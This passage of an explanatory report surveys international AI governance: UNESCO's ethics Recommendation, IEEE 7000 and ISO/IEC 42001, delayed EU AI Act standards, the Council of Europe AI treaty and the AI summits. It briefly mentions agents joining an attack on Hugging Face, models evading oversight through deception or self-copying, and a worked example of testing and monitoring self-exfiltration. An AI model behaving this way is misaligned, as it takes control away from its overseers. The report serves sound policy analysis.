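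"Commits" is also too strong, because no state signed or ratified the Recommendation, and under UNESCO's constitution a simple majority of the General Conference can adopt one. The figure of 193 is the number of member states in the body that adopted the text, which is weaker evidence of agreement than 193 separate decisions to accept it would be. Experts from 102 member states attended the formal negotiations, and only 70 countries took part in the extra consultations that settled most of the wording. Russia recorded several reservations. Still, no other AI text had the approval of such a wide range of governments at the time, and "nearly universal" fairly describes the membership behind it.

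In July 2025 the US State Department announced that the country would leave UNESCO again, with effect from 31 December 2026. This is part of a broader retreat from international bodies. The Chinese news site 环球网 (2026), in *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会*, reports that the White House ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations in January 2026. Leaving UNESCO will not change the United States' legal duties under the Recommendation, because it had none, and American companies can still use the assessment tools. But UNESCO will have less standing to ask the US government what it has done to implement the Recommendation, and the United States will not vote on any revision.

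### The surveillance clause in practice

Doubts about the ban on mass surveillance began at once. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the members who had just approved it included countries known to use AI for such surveillance. Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's lead spokeswoman on the text, called such technologies invasive but named no country or company that used them, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*.

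Iran's delegates repeatedly had the rapporteur record their disagreements during the talks, on subjects from sanctions to internet indicators, yet her final report lists no objection by Iran, or by anyone else, to the sentence on surveillance. In March 2025 a UN fact-finding mission reported that the Iranian authorities were using drones, facial recognition and a mobile app to identify women who broke the rules on compulsory headscarves. Watching whole streets for uncovered hair is mass surveillance on any ordinary reading. Iran could answer that it is enforcing its own law, and it does not have to defend that answer to anyone, because the Recommendation defines no terms and sets up no body to judge complaints. Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's head at the time, described this arrangement accurately when the text was adopted, saying that member states have "the responsibility to apply" it, as quoted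 in Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*.

One bad case doesn't prove that the clause had no influence elsewhere. Supporters can point to the EU's AI Act, though the EU would probably have passed its bans without UNESCO. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), praised the language on mass surveillance as something the draft Act sorely lacked. The Act that the EU eventually passed bans social scoring, with fines for breaches, and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. But GPD had noted before UNESCO's vote that the EU was already trying to ban AI systems that posed an unacceptable risk to human rights.

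## Engineering standards that turn values into design requirements

An engineer cannot build "respect for privacy" into a machine until somebody has worked out whose privacy to protect, what would violate it and how to test for a violation. The OECD and UNESCO leave most of that work to governments and companies. Engineering bodies have tried to organise it through technical standards, detailed specifications that companies can follow voluntarily and that contracts or laws can cite.

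The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that also publishes standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi. The first edition of its *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) set out eight principles, including human rights, well-being, transparency and accountability. Alone, this list helps an engineer little more than the OECD's does. But the IEEE also began a series of standards projects, and in 2021 one of them produced IEEE 7000, a procedure for turning values into design requirements.

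### Privacy in a care robot

*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how the procedure works. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, so the account is well informed but not neutral. Suppose a company wants to sell a robot for older people's homes that watches for falls through a camera and sends a picture to a call centre when it detects one.

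The team starts by describing the context of use. It visits homes and learns that people often fall in the bathroom, that the camera would also film nurses and visitors, and that another firm runs the call centre. The analysis has to include that firm, since pictures could leak from there however well the robot protects them. A "Value Lead", who needs to understand both moral philosophy and engineering, guides the work, but the whole team shares responsibility for the ethics.

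The team and a broad group of stakeholders then collect values by answering three questions, each from a different moral theory:

- Which human, social or economic values would the robot help or harm if people used it at scale? (utilitarianism)
- How would it affect the character of the people involved in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the principles at stake do team members consider important enough to preserve in society? (duty ethics)

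Where the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it. A resident might answer that nobody should see her undressed, and a nurse that she doesn't want her employer watching her work. Both answers concern privacy, which becomes a "core value", and their specific wishes become its "value qualities". The team then adds qualities that nobody mentioned but that the law or the philosophical literature recognises, such as the right to have recordings deleted.

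Next, executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values using seven criteria. For example, the company must not use people merely as a means, its leaders must be able to accept personal responsibility for the ranking, and they must consider existing ethical guidelines. Suppose they put safety first and privacy second.

The team turns each value quality into an "ethical value requirement", preferably with a threshold that someone can test. It then asks what could stop the robot from meeting the requirement, and designs a control against each threat. It records the whole chain in a Value Register, where an entry might look like this:

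| Link in the chain | Entry for the care robot |
|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Nobody sees the resident undressed |
| Requirement | No picture leaves the home unless she has fallen; at most one mistaken picture per home per year |
| Threat | The robot mistakes kneeling by the bath for a fall |
| Control | The robot first sends only an outline of her body; the operator calls her and gets a picture only if she does not answer |

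Finally, the team checks the design against the requirement. In a three-month trial in 50 homes, the threshold allows 12 mistaken pictures (50 × ¼ = 12.5). Suppose an early version without the outline sends 30. The team could make the fall detector less sensitive, but the robot would then miss more real falls, which is worse because safety ranks above privacy. If the team adds the outline instead, the number falls to nine and the robot passes, provided the extra phone call does not delay help too much. Other requirements depend more on management than on technology, such as limiting which call-centre staff can open the pictures. If new problems appear once the robot is on sale, the company enters them in the register and repeats the analysis.

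### A common procedure without common values

IEEE 7000 does not require the company to rank privacy second or to accept only one mistaken picture a year. Spiekermann and Winkler even want teams to avoid official lists of principles while they collect values, because a list can bias what people notice. They describe an exercise in which students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking older customers' location inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a list of principles named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Others, who had visited the shop and talked to customers, found that helpfulness mattered most and that customers cared less about privacy if tracking got them quick service. This is weak evidence against lists, because the groups differed both in whether they had read one and in whether they had met customers.

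International principles apply again at the ranking stage, where laws and existing guidelines would probably move privacy back up. But the results can still differ a lot between countries. In 2017, according to the same paper, Amazon's Alexa answered "I am so sad" with "I wish I had arms to cuddle you", while the assistant of the Russian company Yandex answered "No one said life is a fun event". Both companies could follow IEEE 7000 and keep these answers, which will not satisfy anyone who wants the same ethical limits everywhere. But each company would have to write down why it chose its answer, so outsiders could dispute its specific reasons.

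It is mostly unknown whether the procedure leads to better products. Students who applied it to a telemedicine start-up's platform found 54 ways the platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. But identifying more potential harms does not necessarily reduce harm in use, and people who helped develop the method also ran these studies. The method is also demanding. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, though he said he would use it again.

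### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI in general, whereas IEEE 7000 covers the design of a particular system. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI policy, clear responsibilities, procedures for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits, and a way to correct problems the audits find. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements.

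The bank whose lending model marks down whole districts could get this certificate. The auditor would ask whether the bank has a procedure for assessing unfair effects, whether staff followed it, and whether managers acted on the results. A good auditor might notice that nobody had compared applicants from different postcodes, but does not have to run test applications through the model, and the standard sets no maximum gap in approval rates between ethnic groups. The certificate is therefore weak evidence about how the model treats people, though it is decent evidence that the bank is well organised. UNESCO's impact assessment at least examines the individual project.

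### Why one country cannot block an ISO standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. Some are government agencies, while others, such as Britain's BSI, are not. Experts draft a standard in a committee and the national bodies vote on it. Under ISO's rules, a draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, it takes eight votes against to block a draft.

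ISO also decides by consensus, but its definition does not require unanimity, only that no important group sustains its opposition on a substantial point. In the talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, a single state can block a decision. Countries can tolerate ISO's rule because the standards are voluntary, so an outvoted country can ignore them, at least in principle. World Trade Organization rules make ignoring them harder, since governments must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate.

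The EU has partly departed from international AI standards. The European Commission asked for a separate European standard because, according to its *General FAQ*, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. Companies that already use the ISO standard can build on their existing systems, because BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) maps the Act's obligations to those systems.

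### The European standards and their delay

Standards have more legal force under the AI Act than they usually do. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and credit scoring, are fairly general, and European standards are supposed to supply the detail. Once the Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the corresponding duties unless a regulator proves otherwise.

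The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for these standards in May 2023, and renewed the request in its *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025). The request covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria", not only descriptions of good management.

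CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. The renewed request, dated 23 June 2025, gave them ten more weeks, until 31 August, and they missed that deadline too. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described an exceptional shortcut. If national members back a draft at the enquiry stage, it skips the formal vote, and their comments go into the next version. This saves time, but companies may rely on a standard with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

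The first of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*), about 18 months after the original deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, describes all the other requested standards as still under development. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so it will probably need another extension.

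These delays helped to postpone parts of the AI Act. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and moved the start of the high-risk duties for uses such as lending from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the start moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU (2026) attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance, and also to governments that were slow to set up national authorities. Under the transitional rules, a lending model on the market before December 2027 can generally stay there without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly.

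The Commission had proposed to tie the start of the duties to the readiness of supporting tools such as standards. The final text sets fixed dates instead, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties should therefore apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, although legislators could postpone them a second time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, a problem that better standards would not fully solve.

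Some also complain about who writes the standards. A standard on bias could in effect settle what the bank must do about postcodes, which is a political question as much as a technical one. Yet the drafts are confidential, as the European Trade Union Confederation points out in its *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In May 2025 a complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the drafting committee, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, shows that the problem remains unresolved.

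### Good process, bad behaviour

The main objection to process standards is that a developer can follow every step and still release a model that misbehaves. The bank could document its data, log each decision and appoint a supervisor, and its model could still refuse people because of their address. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) acknowledge part of the problem in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, where they list the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is among the challenges for their method. The legal presumption could worsen the problem by giving companies a defence based on paperwork. For now this risk is limited because EN 18286 covers only quality management duties, so a bank that follows it gets no presumption that its model is accurate.

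Defenders reply that a legal duty cannot be checked without a defined process. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify, and notes that ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed from the beginning. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as one of several, alongside those for risk management, cybersecurity and logging. One could add that a test only shows how a model behaved on the cases the testers thought of, whereas a process can require the company to retest after every update and keep the records a regulator needs after an accident.

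This is a good answer to anyone who thinks process standards are useless. It doesn't answer the complaint that they are insufficient, and the European standards that should set requirements for accuracy and robustness are among the unfinished ones. Setting such requirements is hard even for a single value. The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) asks what threshold of bias would be acceptable for certifying a system as fair, and argues that society has to agree on the answer. (The lack of agreed measures is also an obstacle to treaties.)

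No international standard yet appears to test for alignment in the narrow sense. ISO and IEC have published methods for measuring how well a model classifies cases, but these methods compare the model's answers with labels that someone has supplied. The bank's first model would therefore score very well, even though its twelve-month labels were faulty.

The Commission's request comes closer. It defines accuracy as the system's ability "to perform the task for which it has been designed" and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy. Under that definition the bank's model should fail, because its task was to find loans that borrowers would repay in full. But the provider selects the metric, so a bank that doesn't see the fault in its measure could still use it to declare the model accurate. The definition also fits AI agents badly, because a test that checked only whether agents completed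 their task would have counted the attack on Hugging Face as a success.

The Commission's request for standards covers only high-risk systems. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, which most agents run on. It refers developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not create a presumption that they comply with the law.

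## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, best known for the European Court of Human Rights. It is separate from the EU, although all 27 EU states belong to it. In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was the first international treaty to create legal duties about AI in general. Unlike the OECD and UNESCO recommendations, it will bind the governments that ratify it. As of early December 2026, too few have ratified it for it to enter into force.

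### From a feasibility study to a treaty

In 2019 the Council of Europe set up a committee to study whether an AI treaty was feasible. The committee delivered a paper on the treaty's possible contents in December 2021. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, then told a successor committee to write a framework convention. The ministers asked for "general common principles" that were also "conducive to innovation" (quoted in the treaty's explanatory report, Council of Europe, 2024), rather than a detailed code.

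Eleven non-member states also took part in the negotiations: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. They were formally observers, but they could sign the finished treaty on the same terms as members. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry observed.

The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies that use AI for their own purposes. The organisation's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of national parliamentarians, had called for the treaty to cover them since 2020. In December 2023 the Council of Europe (2023) published the draft from the second of three readings, and governments still had reservations about every provision. They finished negotiating in March 2024 with a compromise. The treaty covers public bodies directly,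 and each government chooses how to deal with companies.

PACE welcomed the draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, campaigns for countries to join the treaty and apply it fully to companies. PACE could only give an opinion, which DataGuidance's *International* (2024) dates to 18 April. In it, PACE urged member states to apply the whole treaty to private actors when they ratified. Foreign ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, when ten parties signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU.

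### What governments must do

All the duties fall on governments. In the treaty text, which the Council of Europe (2024) published in English and French, seven articles set out principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Most of them tell each party to "adopt or maintain" measures. "Maintain" matters a lot here, because a government that considers its existing laws good enough can keep them and change nothing. According to the explanatory report, the measures can even be "non-legally binding", such as official guidance. A state could therefore meet some of its binding duties by sending out a circular. (The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is good evidence of what the negotiators meant.)

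According to the same report, the treaty is meant to ensure that existing human rights apply to AI, not to create new ones. If a country already forbids ethnic discrimination in lending, for example, the article on equality adds no new prohibition for a bank whose model gives lower scores to whole districts. The rules on risk assessment and remedies could be new, however.

The treaty's wording is stronger for some principles than for others. Governments must "ensure" accountability for harm to human rights, but they need only take measures "as appropriate" to "promote" reliability. These measures "could include" requirements on quality and security. Reliability is the principle closest to alignment in the narrow sense. If banks trained their models on a faulty measure of repayment, a government could probably satisfy the reliability article by publishing advice on good data. The treaty also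 has no equivalent of the OECD's clause on overriding or retiring a system that misbehaves. On safe innovation, it only calls on governments to enable supervised test environments.

The article on risk is more demanding and requires governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply throughout a system's life, account for the severity and likelihood of harm, and include monitoring and documentation. "Where appropriate", they must also consider the views of the people affected and require tests before a system's first use and after significant changes.

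The explanatory report lists creditworthiness decisions among the uses that could lead to violations. A government that took the article seriously would make the bank compare applicants from different postcodes before launching the model and again after retraining it. A less willing government could decide that tests were not appropriate for lending.

The treaty bans no use of AI. Each party need only "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that made this assessment and decided against a ban would comply. UNESCO's Recommendation, by contrast, rejects social scoring and mass surveillance outright. The treaty's preamble opposes repressive uses of AI, including "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", but a preamble imposes no duties. As in the UNESCO talks, governments seem to have accepted strict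 wording more easily where it did not bind them.

The articles on remedies are the most useful ones for the applicant whom the bank refused, if her government applies them to private banks. The government must then ensure that the bank documents relevant information about a system that could significantly affect human rights, that she can get enough of this information to contest the decision, and that she can complain to an authority. The OECD and UNESCO texts only recommend such measures.

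The treaty requires remedies only for human rights violations, and only to the extent that a country's other international obligations already require them. The same article therefore requires less of a state that has accepted few human rights treaties than of one that has accepted many.

Each party must also set up or designate an independent body to oversee compliance, with adequate powers and resources. The party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations but cannot impose fines. Governments must settle disputes about the treaty by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the treaty gives no court the power to hear a complaint from the applicant.

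In a Council of Europe country, she could still go to the European Court of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights, once she had exhausted the national courts. The AI treaty might help her there indirectly. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that the treaty's principles can guide the development of human rights standards. Judges could use them to interpret existing rights in cases where a model made the decision. That would give the principles some legal effect without a new enforcement mechanism, but only if judges choose to use them.

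### What the exemptions leave out

The treaty does not cover national defence. Its exemption for national security is worded more narrowly. A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions. States already have those obligations, so the exemption mainly frees them from the treaty's procedures, such as risk assessment, documentation and independent oversight.

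When police use facial recognition at a demonstration, the government has to assess the risks to freedom of assembly and give people a way to complain, unless it treats this as a matter of national security. The treaty does not define national security, so in practice each government decides for itself what counts. Other parties could object in the conference, but the EU is unlikely to. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), EU governments told the Commission to refrain from discussing AI activities related to national security there.

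The treaty also exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The bank can test a new model on old loan records without coming under the treaty, but probably not on real applicants.

The research exemption works less well for developers of AI agents. An unreleased agent with internet access could harm people outside the company during a test. The exception to the exemption would then bring the test back under the treaty, but this would help only if somebody had recognised the danger in time. It is also unclear whether a model used only inside the developer's own company counts as "made available for use". The exemption leaves intact the parties' duty to exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks, including those that arise in research.

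### Three answers on private companies

Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the treaty to the use of AI by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. Under subparagraph (b), each party must "address" the risks from all other private actors' use of AI in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. If a city hires a bank to hand out subsidised housing loans, the bank's model falls under (a) for those loans and under (b) when the bank uses it for its ordinary loans.

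A government must declare whether it will apply the treaty's main chapters to companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three declarations.

| Party and date | What it declared | What this would mean for a private bank |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 5 September 2024 | It will apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to private actors | The treaty's principles and its rules on risk and remedies would cover the bank as they cover a public agency |
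| Ukraine, 15 May 2025 | It will take "other appropriate measures" | The bank's duties depend on measures that the declaration does not describe |
| EU, 15 May 2026 | It will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors through the AI Act; other EU law may contribute | The bank has the duties that EU law gives it |

Norway's declaration is the clearest, and it is what PACE had asked for. The EU's is worded almost as strongly, but it adds less because the EU will implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, according to the Council of the European Union. In practice, EU legislators therefore decide how the treaty applies to the bank. About two months after the EU ratified the treaty, they postponed the Act's high-risk duties for lending until December 2027. This did not breach the treaty, which was not in force, but it shows how little ratification had constrained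 them.

An applicant in the EU has other protection in the meantime. The laws that the Council lists include the data protection regulation and the directive on equal treatment irrespective of racial or ethnic origin. Both are much older than the treaty, so their effects are not due to it.

Ukraine has kept the most freedom, but its declaration does not fully exempt companies. Its measures must still be consistent with the treaty's object and purpose, and no party may use such a declaration to limit its existing human rights obligations. A good law on AI in banking could satisfy both conditions, and perhaps a voluntary code could too. The treaty offers little basis for judging in advance which would be enough.

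Governments may wait until ratification to make their choice and may change it at any time. The Dutch database lists no declaration from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan or Israel. The treaty's effect on most of the large AI companies based in signatory countries is therefore still undecided.

### Two ratifications out of five

The EU was the first to ratify. The Commission proposed signing in June 2024 (EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)264*, 2024), and the EU signed that September. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Parliament's summary of the vote, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, presents the treaty partly as a way to protect children from manipulative chatbots. That is a generous reading, since under the article on children, governments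 need only take "due account" of children's needs and vulnerabilities. EU governments approved the treaty on 21 April, and the EU ratified it in Chișinău on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

Signatures came slowly after the first day. Montenegro signed in November 2024, seven more parties signed during 2025, and three signed in the first half of 2026, including Albania, which became the 21st signatory on 15 June. Six of the 11 non-European participants have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

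Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the AI treaty on 28 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Dutch database is out of date and still shows the EU as the only party to have ratified. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified conventions on organ trafficking and the protection of lawyers on the same day, so it may have been catching up on treaties in general more than showing a special interest in AI. The Council of Europe's November update listed no further action on the AI treaty.

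The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three, because it is not itself a member. The position is therefore:

| Requirement | Needed | Reached | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratifications in total | 5 | 2 (EU, Bosnia and Herzegovina) | 3 |
| From Council of Europe members | 3 | 1 (Bosnia and Herzegovina) | 2 |

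For example, ratifications by Norway, Switzerland and Japan would be enough, but those by Norway, Japan and Canada would not. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. Even if all three ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, it could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

The EU has made the member-state condition harder to meet. Because EU law already covers most of the same ground, the Council of the European Union concluded that only the EU should become a party, not its 27 member states. Under the current arrangement, EU states such as France and Germany therefore cannot supply a missing ratification, so it must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of them have signed (all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye), but only Bosnia and Herzegovina has ratified. At least two more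 of the 19 have to ratify, and any of the four non-signatories would have to sign first.

The same decision could also cause a dispute over voting after the treaty enters into force. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each of its states. If the treaty started with the EU and four other parties with one vote each, the EU would have 27 of the 31 votes. The parties must adopt the voting rules by consensus, so any of them could block this. In that case, the Commission should propose letting the EU's states join the treaty alongside the EU, which would also give them a large majority.

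Even once in force, the treaty might at first cover only a small part of the world's AI development. The EU would bring in a very large market, but foreign companies that sell AI there already have to follow the AI Act. China did not help write the treaty, so it could join only by invitation after entry into force, and every existing party would have to agree.

### What the concessions to the United States bought

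Critics accuse the United States of resisting automatic coverage of private companies, and say negotiators diluted the text to win its signature. They argue that the other governments gave up the most important part of the treaty, because companies build most AI systems and use many of them. CAIDP calls the unequal treatment of public and private actors a potentially significant loophole.

The critics are probably right that the choice in Article 3(1)(b) was a concession, because a treaty that covered everyone would not have needed it. Blaming the United States for all of the weak wording is less fair, since the ministers had asked for general principles before the drafting committee began work. The EU also has its own reasons to defend the exemption for national security, which it regards as the sole responsibility of each member state.

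The concession has achieved very little so far. The United States signed the treaty on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. It has since been pulling out of international organisations, which makes ratification unlikely any time soon. If it did ratify, it could still choose "other appropriate measures" for its companies. It could also use the federal clause, the only reservation the treaty allows, to limit its obligations in matters that fall to the individual states. That could matter because states have passed some of the country's main AI laws.

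Supporters of the compromise reply that it is better to start with a broad treaty and tighten it later. Formal amendment is a poor way to do this, because the Committee of Ministers has to approve an amendment and every party has to accept it before it takes effect. A government that joined because the treaty was weak could block an amendment to strengthen it, and each new party adds another possible veto.

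A protocol is more promising, because states that want stricter rules could agree on one without waiting for the others. The preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues. An early draft spoke of "further binding or non-binding instruments" for specific sectors, and the final text leaves both possibilities open. Norway and like-minded countries could, for instance, write a protocol that applied the risk and remedy rules to all private lenders. Critics could answer that these countries might have agreed on such rules in 2024 without making concessions to anyone. Still, a protocol would be easier to negotiate once a conference and shared definitions existed. Individual governments can also go further on their own, since the treaty expressly permits wider protection and lets them replace a weak declaration with a strong one. They can also replace a strong declaration with a weak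 one, or leave the treaty on a little over three months' notice.

Supporters of the AI treaty can take some encouragement from the Council of Europe's older treaties. Countries far beyond Europe have joined its Convention on Cybercrime, including Seychelles and Kazakhstan in September and October 2026. States from outside the organisation have also joined its data protection convention, which opened for signature in 1981 and entered into force in 1985. But governments did not agree on the protocol to modernise that convention until 2018, 37 years after it opened, and a similar delay would push stricter rules for AI companies into the 2060s.

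## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The Council of Europe spent about five years writing a treaty that is still not in force. Since November 2023, governments have also met at a series of AI summits, each of which produced non-binding joint texts. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England, dealt mainly with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) and the risk of people losing control of it. The summit texts are therefore good evidence of what states would agree to on alignment in the narrow sense, and of whether they kept to those positions as more states took part.

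| Summit text | Countries endorsing | US | UK | China | Wording on control or alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28, later 29 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | "misuse or misalignment" |
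| Paris Statement, February 2025 | 58, later 61 | No | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The EU endorsed all five.

### Bletchley and "human intent"

In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU traced the risks of frontier AI to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second closely matches the narrow definition of alignment. The OECD's principles had nothing so direct until six months later, when the OECD added a clause on "undesired behaviour". The governments also accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a subject dropped from UNESCO's recommendation during drafting. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

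The United States and China both endorsed this wording, which was probably the summit's main achievement. The declaration committed them to little, because it sets no limit on what anyone may build. Governments resolved to study the risks together and to write their own policies, which could differ with "national circumstances". They only encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

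The governments also listed fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight in the declaration as issues that need attention. But the agenda they set concerns frontier models, so the declaration does not help, for example, a loan applicant whom a bank's model rejects because of her postcode.

### Seoul and the word "misalignment"

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. States issued three texts there, all included in the Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the first day, the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU agreed on the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on scientific cooperation. They treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals and did not mention alignment.

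Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went much further the next day. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also acknowledged the need to prevent the "misuse or misalignment" of highly capable agents. No other summit text is this specific. A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. Alignment is mostly about propensities, such as the one shown by the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face without anyone intending it.

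China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but endorsed neither of these texts, and it is unclear why. The leaders' promise to "protect and promote democratic values" may have put it off, but the ministers' statement has no such phrase. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that China did not rule out taking part later. Brazil and Ireland, which had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico is new on it.

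The ministers also planned to define the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

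Companies did promise to set thresholds of their own. Sixteen of them accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. Others joined later, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records, which brought the total to 20. The full text is also in the policy database AGORA, under AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertakes to:

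1. assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, and explain how it chose them;
3. describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or protecting unreleased models from theft;
4. lay down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy the model at all;
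5. publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, and give public reasons if its approach changes.

Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous if it can copy itself to an outside server once in 20 attempts. A new model succeeds three times. The developer cuts off the model's access to the open internet, adds a second system that watches its commands, and repeats the test. If the model now fails to copy itself in all 20 attempts, the developer may release it. A careful developer would run many more attempts, because 20 failures in a row only show, at 95% confidence, that the true success rate is below about 14%. If the model still copies itself and no other safeguard helps, the developer has promised to stop.

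This is more concrete than anything the states accepted, and a company that kept the fourth promise would sometimes have to give up a valuable product. But the company chooses the threshold, designs the test and judges the result, and it has to take advice from its government only "as appropriate". It could also raise the threshold from one success in 20 to five in 20 without breaking the commitments, as long as it published its reasons, but this would make the promise to stop much less useful.

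### How many companies kept the promise

The easiest promise to check is the publication of a framework. According to a civil society tracker cited by ITU, six of the original 16 companies had fully met the commitments after the February 2025 deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

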